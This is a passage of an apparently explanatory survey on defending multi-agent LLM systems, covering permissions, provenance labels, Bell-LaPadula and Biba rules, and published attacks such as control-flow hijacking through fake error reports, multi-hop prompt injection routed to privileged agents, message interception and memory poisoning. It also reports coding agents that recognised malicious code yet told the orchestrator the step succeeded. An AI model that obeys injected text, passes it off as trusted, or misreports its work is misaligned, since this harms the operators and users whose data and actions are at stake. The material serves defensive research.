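# Access control and memory protection for LLM agents: structural defences against topology-level attacks

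## Agents, memory, permissions and the two layers of defence

In research on large language models (LLMs), an agent is a language model run in a loop. It receives a task, chooses an action such as a web search or a database query, reads the result, and chooses again. The agent acts by calling ordinary programs, known as tools, and many agents also keep a memory, a store of text that they can consult later. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory or delegated actions. Access control determines what each agent may read, write or call, while memory protection determines what may enter the memory and what later readers may do with it.

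Research on the security of such systems is young. In *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 247 papers, of which three dated from 2023 and 121 from 2025. That literature focuses mainly on prompt injection and tool hijacking, while corrupted memory and attacks that spread between agents are newer concerns. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. For example, a support ticket might contain a line telling the agent to forward the customer list.

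LLM agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text that tools return all enter a single context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing inside that context gives one source more privilege than another. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form became part of a command. Programmers solved it by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this solution does not carry over to LLMs because a database parser separates code from data by grammar, and natural language has no grammar of that kind.

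### A system of four agents

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a small pipeline in which a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor communicate through a shared state. Their Supervisor was fixed code that called no model. The running example below makes all four components agents, lets the Researcher read the open web, and adds a shared memory that persists after a task ends.

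| Agent | Can read | Can write | Can call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | the user's request; shared memory | assignments to the other agents | no outside tools |
| Researcher | its assignment; web pages; shared memory | summaries and proposed changes, to shared memory | web search and page retrieval |
| Validator | its assignment; shared memory | approvals and refusals, to shared memory | no outside tools |
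| Executor | its assignment; shared memory | a log of completed actions, to shared memory | the database: read, change, delete |

Suppose a company uses the system to maintain a supplier database, and an employee asks it to correct outdated addresses. The Supervisor assigns the search. The Researcher visits the suppliers' websites and stores a summary with proposed changes. The Validator reads the summary and stores an approval, and the Executor makes the changes and logs them.

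The employee, the four agents and the database service are each a principal, meaning a party with its own identity and authority. The term goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and thus as its unit of accountability. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count principals by interaction rather than by number of models. Four agents that run on one model are still four principals if the system addresses them separately.

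### Topology and topology-level attacks

A system's topology is its pattern of connections: which agents can message which others, which memory each can read or write, and which tools each holds. In the example, the web has no direct connection to the database, but an indirect path exists. Text on a web page can reach the Researcher's summary, the summary can influence the Validator, and the Validator's approval prompts the Executor to act.

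An attacker could use that path by writing on a supplier's website that the compliance department has approved deleting a competitor's record. The Researcher summarises the page faithfully and proposes the deletion. The Validator finds the claim in shared memory under the Researcher's name, takes it for an internal finding, and approves. The Executor sees a proper approval and deletes the record. Every handoff looks normal to the agent that performs it. A topology-level attack is one whose success depends in this way on how agents, memories and tools connect, and not only on the wording of one message.

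To test whether an attack fits the definition, Yang and colleagues propose cutting the connection and running the attack again. If the harm persists unchanged, the multi-agent system inherited a weakness of the single agent. If the harm becomes rarer or smaller, the connection amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination of agents produced it. The test doesn't suit harms such as collusion, which exist only among several parties, so there the experimenter has to keep the relation and vary it. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of inherited or amplified effects, but only six compared the multi-agent system with a single principal. Without that comparison, a successful attack on a team of agents is weak evidence that the team structure caused the harm.

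*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that ranks agents and information by security level. It uses the term "topology-based attacks" more narrowly, for attacks that exploit relationships between agents and authorization hierarchies to reach sensitive information. It separately lists memory-based attacks, which manipulate stored data through misinformation or a false identity. This division suits the paper's model, a directed graph in which agents are the nodes, communication links are the edges, and each memory belongs to one agent.

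A shared memory does not fit that picture well, because it acts as an edge between agents. When the Researcher stores a summary and the Validator reads it, the Researcher influences the Validator just as it would by sending a message. Yang and colleagues separate memory from messages because what an agent writes into memory can bring an influence back after the original exchange has ended. In an experiment in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a second agent repeated a first agent's unsafe decision from its journal in 42 of 62 runs. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document retrieved during a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

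Memory thus connects agents with each other and sessions with later sessions, and both kinds of connection make it part of the topology. Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content stored so that it has an effect later. It is a topology-level attack whenever the harm depends on the link between the writer and a later reader, even if that reader is the same agent on another day. The drawback of this wide definition is that it groups memory with communication links. Yang and colleagues treat communication links, the architecture of stored state and the placement of authority as three separate dimensions of a system, and they warn that designers often change several at once. If an experiment changes both the message links and the memory, its results cannot show which change mattered.

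### The older vocabulary of permissions and labels

Most structural ideas in this field come from the computer security of the 1970s and 1980s. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user gets only the permissions the job requires. For example, an Executor that corrects addresses doesn't need permission to delete records. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. The teaching page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls this principle the core of access control today.

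A reference monitor performs those checks. The concept is James Anderson's, and Narisetty and colleagues give its three requirements: the system must invoke the monitor on every access, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes such a monitor for agents. All tool calls, memory writes, messages and delegation requests must pass through it. The model's output is only a proposal, and an agent needs a capability to have it accepted. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. In *DelegateGuard*, an agent can give a helper a narrower capability than its own but never a wider one. When the monitor revokes a capability, it also revokes every capability derived from it.

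Permissions can also take the form of an access control list, which is attached to an object and names the principals that may use it. Hierarchical permissioning assigns ranked levels to agents and information, then compares those levels to decide who may read, write or instruct.

None of these devices, applied to the Executor alone, stops the attack through the supplier's website if the Executor legitimately has permission to delete. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged one tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The attacker in the example doesn't need their own access to the database because they use the Executor's. Safin and colleagues apply Hardy's idea to chains of agents, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) uses it to describe failures in software frameworks for building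 agents.

To protect the deputy, the system has to know where a request came from as well as who handed it over. Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of data and the steps that produced it. A label is a tag that states the data's trust (integrity) or secrecy (confidentiality) and stays with the data as programs process it. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) is the classical source for the arithmetic of labels, and work on agents such as *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) still cites it alongside Hardy. Denning orders the labels, and any result computed from several inputs takes a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs. With two integrity levels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, a summary *s* that the Researcher makes from the employee's request *r* and a web page *w* has integrity

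I(*s*) = min(I(*r*), I(*w*)) = min(1, 0) = 0.

For secrecy, the rule uses the maximum, so a text with one confidential source is confidential. Information-flow control combines this propagation with rules that restrict where data can go based on its label. In the example, one rule might be that text of integrity 0 cannot authorize a deletion.

Labels help only if they are accurate and stay attached to the content. Laundering means making untrusted content look trusted by passing it through a summary, a trusted tool or false corroboration. The example system launders the supplier's sentence if its memory records the Researcher, not the web page, as the source. Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most schemes treat the user's own input as trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues note that when a user pastes in hostile text, it gets a trusted label. *Conflux* (2026) offers a theorem about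 its own defence that explicitly assumes accurate provenance for every input to the model, including inputs that only influence the choice of tool or recipient.

### Structural and linguistic-layer defences

A structural defence is enforced by code outside the model, through permissions, data labels or separated storage. A linguistic-layer defence works on the text or on how the model reads it. Examples include filters, warning labels, injection-resistant training and review by a second model. Safin and colleagues' pipeline had one of each. Before any database call, code at the Executor verified a signed, single-use token for one task, then checked the proposed action against an independent policy. The linguistic-layer defence was an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator, an extra call to the same language model with instructions to remove statements claiming that another agent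 had already reviewed or approved the task.

On the supplier's website, the Observer may detect the sentence about the compliance department and cut it. If subtler wording gets past it, the Validator may approve the deletion. The policy lookup then blocks the deletion, whatever the web page says, provided that the policy allows only address changes for this task. The protection depends largely on that condition. If the employee had asked for obsolete records to be deleted, the policy would have to allow deletions, and the choice of record would still depend on text from the web. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about leaks, noting that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved recipient but not from telling an approved one too much.

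The Validator is a linguistic-layer defence because it decides by reading, although its position resembles that of a second signatory in the two-party approval schemes security engineers have long favoured. What it reads comes from the Researcher, so in the example a single web page can supply both the proposal and the grounds for approving it. According to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the separation degenerates once agents can route approvals through one another.

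The names of the two layers are not standard. Narisetty and colleagues write of "in-band" and "out-of-band" defences, and *Conflux* uses "model-level" and "system-level". Tran and colleagues contrast agent-centric defences with deterministic enforcement. Wang and colleagues sort defences into text, model and execution levels, the first two of which correspond roughly to the linguistic layer. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) groups defences differently. Its "envelope" layer includes both permission tiers, which restrict what may enter the context, and tags that help the model recognise malicious content. A tag is a structural defence if code uses it to block data, and a linguistic one if it is only a warning for the model to read.

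*From Models to Services* (2026) argues that structural defences offer a guarantee that does not depend on whether the model resists injection. It also acknowledges that they prevent developers from expressing tasks in which the course of action has to depend on untrusted data. Following the instructions in a supplier's returns form is one such task. *Conflux* aims only to keep an injected agent from gaining authority, since no system-level defence can prevent injection in general without cutting the agent off from untrusted information. Linguistic-layer defences offer weaker guarantees, but they can weigh what a sentence means, which a policy file cannot. Tran and colleagues therefore want both, with fixed rules for clear cases and judgement in context for the rest.

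### The route of an attack and five questions for a defence

Yang and colleagues describe every attack by its route: where the adversary starts, which interfaces the adversary's influence crosses, and what failure results.

| Part of the route | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Adversary position | external (controls outside content or services); user-level (acts through an authorized user interface); member (controls one or more agents); infrastructure (controls a shared component, such as the coordinator or memory store) |
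| Interface crossed | admission into the system; message transfer; state propagation through memory and other stored text; authority transfer and action; collective commitment, such as a vote; detection and intervention |
| Resulting failure | loss of containment; loss of independence between agents; corrupted group decision; diverted goal; confidentiality breach; authority used beyond its original purpose or scope; loss of availability or resource isolation |

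The attack on the supplier database starts from an external position. It crosses the admission interface when the Researcher fetches the page, state propagation when the Validator reads the stored summary, and authority transfer when the Executor acts. This is an authority failure, because a permission granted for address corrections results in a deletion that no authorised party requested. If the adversary controlled the memory store itself, the attack would start from the infrastructure position and would not need the Researcher. Adversaries in the same position can still have different powers. Two member adversaries may differ in whether they can alter message routing or hold a delegated tool, and Yang and colleagues ask for both facts in any description of a threat.

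They propose a "contract" for defences, consisting of five questions that any claim of protection should answer. In the running example, the answers for the Executor's check and for the Observer would differ on almost every question.

| Question | Executor's token and policy check | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Which path does it target? | misuse of the Executor's authority | forged approvals on their way to the Validator |
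| What does it observe? | the token, the proposed action and its scope | the Researcher's summary |
| Where does it intervene? | at the database call | before the Validator's review |
| What must it trust? | the policy, and that no call bypasses the check | the model's ability to recognise a forged claim |
| What can it recover? | nothing already in memory | nothing already in memory |

A defence that blocks one step of an attack does not close the path if another route leads to the same harm, and the targeting question guards against the common overstatement that it does. If the Researcher were given database credentials for convenience, the Executor's check would still work but would protect very little. Chu argues for a stronger claim, a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The theorem relies on Chu's own division of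 the system into seven layers.

Yang and colleagues find that studies evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. After the Executor's check blocks the deletion, the forged approval is still in shared memory, and the next task may retrieve it. To repair the system, an operator would have to find the entry and everything that agents derived from it, withdraw any authority granted because of it, and verify the result.

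Studies usually report a defence's performance as two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence switched on. Utility depends on which tasks a study chooses, and the attack success rate depends on what it counts as the goal. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that computed an attack success rate, but they used different units and conditions for success, so 60% in one may not mean the same as 60% in another. The rate can also vary within a single set of trials, depending on where success is measured. Safin and colleagues replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that forged approvals, and left the Executor's check on. The attack success rate was 100% when measured at the Validator, as the design ensured, but 0% when measured at the database.

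## Controlled attacks through links between agents and through memory

Experiments on topology-level attacks give the attacker very different amounts of access. In some, the attacker can only publish a web page and wait for an agent to read it. In others, the attacker rewrites messages in transit or already controls one of the agents. A success rate means little without knowing the attacker's access, because an attack that works 90% of the time from inside the network may be less dangerous in practice than one that works 40% of the time from a public website.

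The percentages are also mostly a historical record, because most of the experiments used GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which AI companies have since replaced several times. The newest models that the researchers attacked, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025. The attack routes are of more lasting interest, because they depend on how developers connect agents.

### Hijacking the flow of control

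In many multi-agent systems a central agent, the orchestrator, reads the other agents' reports and decides which of them acts next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the data agents produce from metadata, such as status reports and error messages, which the system uses to coordinate its work. Their attack, control-flow hijacking, targets the metadata.

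The attacker controls a single file or web page and writes in it a fake error report claiming that the system must take another step before it can read the content. The agent that opens the file or page passes the report to the orchestrator, which assigns the step to an agent that can run code. That agent then runs the attacker's program. In the supplier example, the Researcher would report a technical problem with a page, and the Supervisor would tell the Executor to fix it. The attacker's request would reach the Executor laundered as a colleague's status report.

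Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, although CrewAI ran only with the OpenAI models. They repeated each variant of the attack ten times and counted a success when the system was about to execute the attacker's code. For a malicious web page, they report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. The published AutoGen averages of 58% to 64% are probably too low. The model-by-model results for the web page average 67% to 77%, and the published range matches the results for a local file, so the paper seems to have swapped the two sets of averages. With GPT-4o-mini in AutoGen's round-robin arrangement, where agents take turns in a fixed order, the attack succeeded every time.

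Three older prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the same frameworks, and GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly. But refusals by individual agents did not protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a warning not to execute it, and the code executor ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the program to be run.

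Round-robin systems were vulnerable too, so the attack does not need an orchestrator that chooses the next agent. It may be enough that an agent that reads untrusted files shares a conversation with one that executes code. It is harder to say how much the division into agents contributes, because Triedman and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks on the same systems, not with attacks on a single agent holding the same tools, the comparison Yang and colleagues ask for. Part of the gap between 1% and 45% may also reflect better tailoring, since the older templates were not written for these systems.

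### Routing an attack to a privileged agent

Agents that can delete files or run commands often have no direct contact with the outside world. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could still reach them through a web page or document. They first tested two existing attacks, Crescendo and a method based on deceptive pop-up windows. These succeeded in 36.7% to 76.7% of attempts against single agents, but in 0% against three multi-agent frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL).

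The two results are hard to compare directly because success meant different things. An attack on a single agent succeeded if the agent clicked a malicious pop-up or gave an incorrect output, whereas an attack on a multi-agent system succeeded only if the system carried out a harmful action, such as deleting a file. The zero for multi-agent systems may reflect this harder goal as much as any protection from teamwork. A case study of LangManus does show one way a team can help, since the pop-up's harmful instructions reached the Browser agent but not the agents downstream.

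Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to fit the topology. The attacker first sends the system ordinary-looking queries and infers from its answers which agents exist and who passes work to whom. The attacker then plans a route from an exposed agent to a privileged one and writes an instruction for each agent along it, phrased to suit that agent's role. A web page or document carries all the instructions into the system. Keeping the topology secret gave little protection, because the attacker's reconstructions across five topologies averaged 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented agents and links.

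To plan the route, Liang and colleagues treat contamination as a quantity that spreads through the graph. Agent *i* has a taint T*ᵢ*(*t*) between 0 and 1 at step *t*. The influence on it is the average taint of the agents that feed it, raised to a power *p* greater than 1:

I*ᵢ*(*t*) = (average of T*ⱼ*(*t* − 1) over all upstream agents *j*)^*p*

T*ᵢ*(*t*) = T*ᵢ*(*t* − 1) + (1 − T*ᵢ*(*t* − 1)) × I*ᵢ*(*t*)

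If *p* is 1.4 and a clean agent has one fully tainted source and one clean one, its taint rises to 0.5^1.4, or about 0.38, after one step. If the sources don't change, it rises to about 0.61 after the next. An agent whose only source is fully tainted reaches 1 immediately. In this model, a second, clean source slows an attack but doesn't stop it. When Liang and colleagues compared the model with real runs on Magentic-One, it overestimated how much of the malicious instruction survived but tracked the differences between agents well.

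The full attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs, depending on the framework, topology, goal and model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1). In the most informative test, the attacker did no reconnaissance, and the exposed agent broadcast the malicious instruction. In tree-shaped systems, the success rate for harmful actions fell from 46–68% to 0–8%. The systems, models and goals stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the attack depends on the topology. However, reconnaissance also reveals the agents' roles, so the drop reflects the loss of knowledge about both topology and roles.

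Liang and colleagues also installed two popular applications, GPT-Researcher and TradingAgents, on their own machines, and their attacks succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%). This rate is not comparable with the earlier range, because the attacker could revise the malicious text up to ten times per scenario and needed four rounds on average. In two of the three failures, the malicious content ended up in an output file that no agent read again. In the third, the exposed input was mostly numerical market indicators, which left little room for instructions. This kind of attack needs a path that carries free text to the privileged agent.

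The paper also proposes a defence, T-Guard, which checks what exposed agents report against what they saw and restricts agents with low trust scores. Its headline blocking rate of 94.8% includes attacks that would have failed anyway. The average success rate fell from 48.4% to 5.2%, so T-Guard stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

### Rewriting messages in transit

The Agent-in-the-Middle attack in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., 2025) assumes a stronger adversary, who can intercept and alter every message addressed to one agent. A language model outside the system reads the intercepted messages and writes instructions for the victim, then revises them after each exchange based on the system's progress toward the attacker's goal. The adversary does not modify the agents, their prompts or their tools. Such interception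 is most plausible in decentralised systems, where agents run on different servers and communicate over a network.

He and colleagues tested teams of three to six GPT-4o agents in AutoGen and Camel. Attacks meant to make the system refuse every request succeeded in 63.8% to 99.3% of cases. Attacks meant to make it produce a specified output succeeded in 40.7% to 98.5%. These aimed to shift the letter of the answer in multiple-choice questions and to add a function that scans the user's directories in programming tasks. The programming goal was easier to achieve, and He and colleagues suggest this is because the extra function does not interfere with the requested program, so the other agents have little reason to object.

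The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's position. On biology questions in a fully connected AutoGen team, the success rate for producing a specified output rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the adversary targeted the third agent to speak instead of the second. In a tree, it rose from 40.7% for an agent at the bottom to 67.4% for its parent. Agents that speak later or are higher in the hierarchy have more influence on the final answer, and fewer agents can correct them afterwards.

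He and colleagues also attacked two systems for software development. In MetaGPT, where work passes down a line of agents, the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, it never succeeded against the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases against the chief technology officer and the programmer. They point out that ChatDev prescribes the goal and output of each phase, which limits what messages can do. But the two vulnerable agents were also the two that took part in writing the code, so the result does not show how much the prescribed goals and outputs helped.

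Ordinary cryptography can counter interception. If agents sign their messages and receivers check the signatures, an outsider on the network can still block a message but cannot forge one. Signatures would not have stopped control-flow hijacking, because in that attack the genuine agent sends the misleading report.

### Attacks in two harmless parts

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, split the malicious content between a trigger phrase in the user's request and a hidden template in the prompt of one remote agent, such as a booking agent from an outside supplier. Neither part is meant to look suspicious or cause harm by itself. The attack takes effect when the system divides the request into segments and sends the one with the trigger to the compromised agent. The attacker must therefore control both the request and the remote agent's prompt.

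The probability of success is roughly the product of two others:

P(success) ≈ P(the trigger reaches the compromised agent) × P(the template then takes effect)

With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded in 73% of episodes when the trigger and template were both present, compared with 5% for the trigger alone and 3% for the template alone. A filter that inspects the request and the agent's prompt separately would find little sign of the attack in either.

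The 73% success rate is weaker evidence about real systems because Arif and colleagues simulated the router. One of the simulated router's parameters sets how strongly the trigger draws a segment toward the compromised agent. The success rate was 22% with that parameter at zero and 73% with it at 0.8. Their optimisation procedure lets the attacker tune the parameter, although their threat model rules out changes to the router. They argue that the parameter stands for wording that exploits a real router's tendencies, but they did not test a real router.

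The study also counted an attack as successful whenever the compromised agent printed a reserved marker word. The two structural defences lowered the success rate, to 62% for restricting agents to an approved list of tools and to 58% for giving each agent only the segment it needed. Since an agent can print a word without calling any tool, the 62% figure does not measure how often a harmful tool call would have got past the list.

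### Leaks and the distance between agents

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a system reveals private information, unlike the attacks described so far, which make a system do something. In its test framework, MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack), one agent receives a private document with invented personal details. Another agent, the attacker, presents its questions as necessary for the shared task, and the rest cooperate normally. The agents exchange messages for up to ten rounds. The leakage rate is the share of personal details that can be recovered from the attacker's final output, either because they appear word for word or because another model judges that they can be inferred.

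Liu and colleagues arranged four to six agents in six patterns, including chains, trees, stars and fully connected graphs. With four agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, the leakage rate was 29.65% in the fully connected graph and 17.47% in the tree. Most leakage happened in the first two or three rounds. Dates and places leaked most, while regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked.

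Distance explains much of the difference between the patterns. In a chain of six agents with the private document at one end, leakage fell steadily as the attacker moved away:

| Links between the document's holder and the attacker | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.80% |
| 2 | 13.46% |
| 3 | 6.41% |
| 4 | 3.53% |
| 5 | 1.28% |

Neighbouring agents in the chain leaked about as much to each other (21.8% to 27.6%) as agents in the fully connected graph did (22.4% to 27.6%). A dense graph seems to leak more on average mainly because more of its agents are neighbours. It therefore matters which agents a designer places next to the one that holds private data.

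These patterns are clearest for Llama-3.1-70B and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o leaked only 1% to 5% in any topology. With four GPT-4o-mini agents, the fully connected graph leaked slightly less than the tree (5.29% compared with 6.57%). Liu and colleagues say the broad pattern holds for these models too, but the differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

Their advice to prefer sparse or hierarchical connections suits leaks but does not carry over to other attacks. Liang and colleagues found trees and stars the most vulnerable to their multi-hop attack, because central agents relay instructions with little loss, while chains and meshes (networks with several routes between agents) gave the other agents more chances to dilute or filter them. By contrast, He and colleagues found chains the most vulnerable to message interception, since no later discussion corrects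 a manipulated message. The safest network shape depends on the attacker's goal and starting point. Restricting particular links, such as those to the agent with private data or the one that can run commands, is a sounder approach than choosing a shape.

### Poisoning memory with less and less access

AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires more access than the other memory attacks. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who places a few adversarial examples in an agent's long-term memory or document store, where they trigger malicious behaviour once the agent retrieves them. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) regard direct access to memory as a strong assumption that limits how far such results apply to deployed systems. An attacker who can write to the store can often do damage in simpler ways.

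In MINJA (Dong et al., 2025), an attacker who can only send queries, like any other user, induces the agent to store malicious records that later steer retrieval toward targets of the attacker's choice. These records can affect other people only if the system keeps several users' interactions in a shared memory, so giving each user a separate memory would confine the damage to the attacker's own sessions.

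Dash and colleagues study an attacker who cannot even send queries and can only plant text in web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs that the agent reads during ordinary work. Such text can enter memory in four ways. The agent may follow an instruction to remember something, or a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant. It may also carry the text into the summary it writes when a session ends or grows too long. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker inserted. In the last three cases, the model selects what to store, so the planted text need not contain a command, and a false statement about company policy may be enough.

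Dash and colleagues first checked whether the malicious content had entered memory. They then opened a new session, asked a related question, and checked whether the stored entry influenced the answer or action. They call the rate of successful storage "attack success" and calculate the rate of influence only over the cases in which storage succeeded. Their average attack success rate of 50.46% is therefore the share of attacks that stored malicious content, whether or not it later influenced the agent.

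They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The "stored and used" columns in the following table estimate how often an attack succeeded from start to finish by multiplying the two published rates.

| Planted text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used, if stored | OpenClaw: stored and used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used, if stored | HERMES: stored and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
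| Direct command to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition aimed at the session summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
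| Task that becomes a stored procedure | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

On OpenClaw, the command that waits for a reply entered memory almost four times as often as the direct command, but the two had nearly the same final effect. The storing rate alone would therefore make the first look far more dangerous than the second. Between agents, it would understate the difference. HERMES stored malicious content about twice as often as OpenClaw, but its start-to-finish rate was eight times as high.

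Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues point to two features of HERMES. First, it has a more permissive policy on what to save and summarises its memory sooner. Second, it loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The experiment did not vary these features one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

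The rates of later use also depend on the test's follow-up question, which was always about the subject of the poisoned entry. In ordinary use, a related question may not come up for weeks, or at all. For email, Slack and web browsing, the test supplied the malicious text in a block labelled as untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

Dash and colleagues excluded memory that several users share. Their results concern the link between an agent and its own later sessions, not the link between the Researcher that writes a summary and the Validator that reads it. The journal experiment in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* is more relevant to the link between Researcher and Validator, although the unsafe content in that experiment came from an agent's own decision.

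### What a defence would have to enforce

The attacks exploit different gaps, so closing one often leaves the others open. A signature proves which agent sent a message but not where its content came from. Strict control over who may write to memory would stop AgentPoison, but not an attack in which an authorised agent stores what it has just read on a website.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Property a defence would have to enforce |
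|---|---|---|
| Control-flow hijacking | a file or web page that an agent reads | text from outside cannot decide which agent acts next or authorise code to run |
| Topology-guided multi-hop attack | a web page or document, plus the ability to query the system | content keeps its untrusted label through every handoff, and privileged agents act on that label, not on the identity of the last sender |
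| Agent-in-the-Middle | the messages addressed to one agent | receivers can verify who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it |
| Conjunctive attack | the user's request and one remote agent's prompt | the system verifies the prompts of outside agents and checks privileged actions against everything that influenced them |
| Leakage between agents (MAMA) | one agent inside the team | private data, including paraphrases of it, reaches only agents entitled to it |
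| AgentPoison | writing to the memory or document store | only authorised principals can write, and readers can detect altered entries |
| MINJA | sending queries as a user | one user's interactions cannot create records that guide another user's tasks |
| Poisoning through web, file or tool content | text that the agent reads during ordinary work | stored entries keep their outside origin through summaries and later sessions, and cannot authorise actions |

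## Formal models: what labels and access rules can guarantee

Military computer systems in the 1970s already had to keep data of different trust levels apart while programs passed it around. Two rule sets from that decade, one for secrecy and one for integrity, still underlie most structural defences for agents. Unlike an experiment, a proof about such rules covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried, but only for the system that the formal model describes.

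### Secrecy and integrity rules on the four-agent system

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote their model to formalise the US Department of Defense's policy on classified information. Each subject (a user or a running program) has a secrecy level, and so does each object (a file, a record, a message). With S for that level, a subject *s* can access an object *o* under two rules:

- No reading up: *s* may read *o* only if S(*s*) ≥ S(*o*).
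- No writing down: *s* may write to *o* only if S(*s*) ≤ S(*o*).

The second rule stops a program that has read a secret from copying it to a place where less privileged readers can find it. Kenneth Biba's model of 1977 protects integrity, here written I, by turning both rules round:

- No reading down: *s* may read *o* only if I(*o*) ≥ I(*s*).
- No writing up: *s* may write to *o* only if I(*o*) ≤ I(*s*).

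To apply the rules to the supplier system, suppose the database contains bank details, which makes it confidential (S = 1). The web is public (S = 0), and a search query counts as writing to the web because outsiders can read the query. The employee's request and the database have integrity 1, and web pages have integrity 0. Each agent's work then largely determines its levels.

| Agent | Secrecy level | Consequence | Integrity level | Consequence |
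|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0, because the Researcher must be able to read its assignments | cannot read the Executor's log | 1, because the Executor must be able to read its assignments | cannot read the Researcher's summaries |
| Researcher | 0, because it sends queries to the web | cannot read the database or the log | 0, because it reads web pages | everything it writes has integrity 0 |
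| Validator | 0 is enough | cannot read the log | 0 or 1 | at 1, it cannot read the summaries; at 0, the Executor cannot read its approvals |
| Executor | 1, because it reads the database | its log is confidential | 1, because it changes the database | cannot read the summaries, or approvals based on them |

Under the secrecy rules, bank details cannot travel from the database through the Executor's log into a search query, but the Supervisor also cannot tell from the log whether the Executor has finished. Under the integrity rules, the false claim on the supplier's website never reaches the Executor, so the deletion fails. A genuine change of address also fails because it must take the same path.

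Information moves from an object *x* to an object *y* when some subject reads *x* and writes *y*. Both rule sets together therefore require

S(*x*) ≤ S(*y*) and I(*x*) ≥ I(*y*).

Data can move only upward in secrecy and only downward in integrity. If a company ranks everything on a single scale L and uses it for both, data can flow from *x* to *y* only when L(*x*) ≤ L(*y*) and L(*x*) ≥ L(*y*), which means L(*x*) = L(*y*). An Executor that outranks the Researcher on this scale could neither send it data nor receive data from it.

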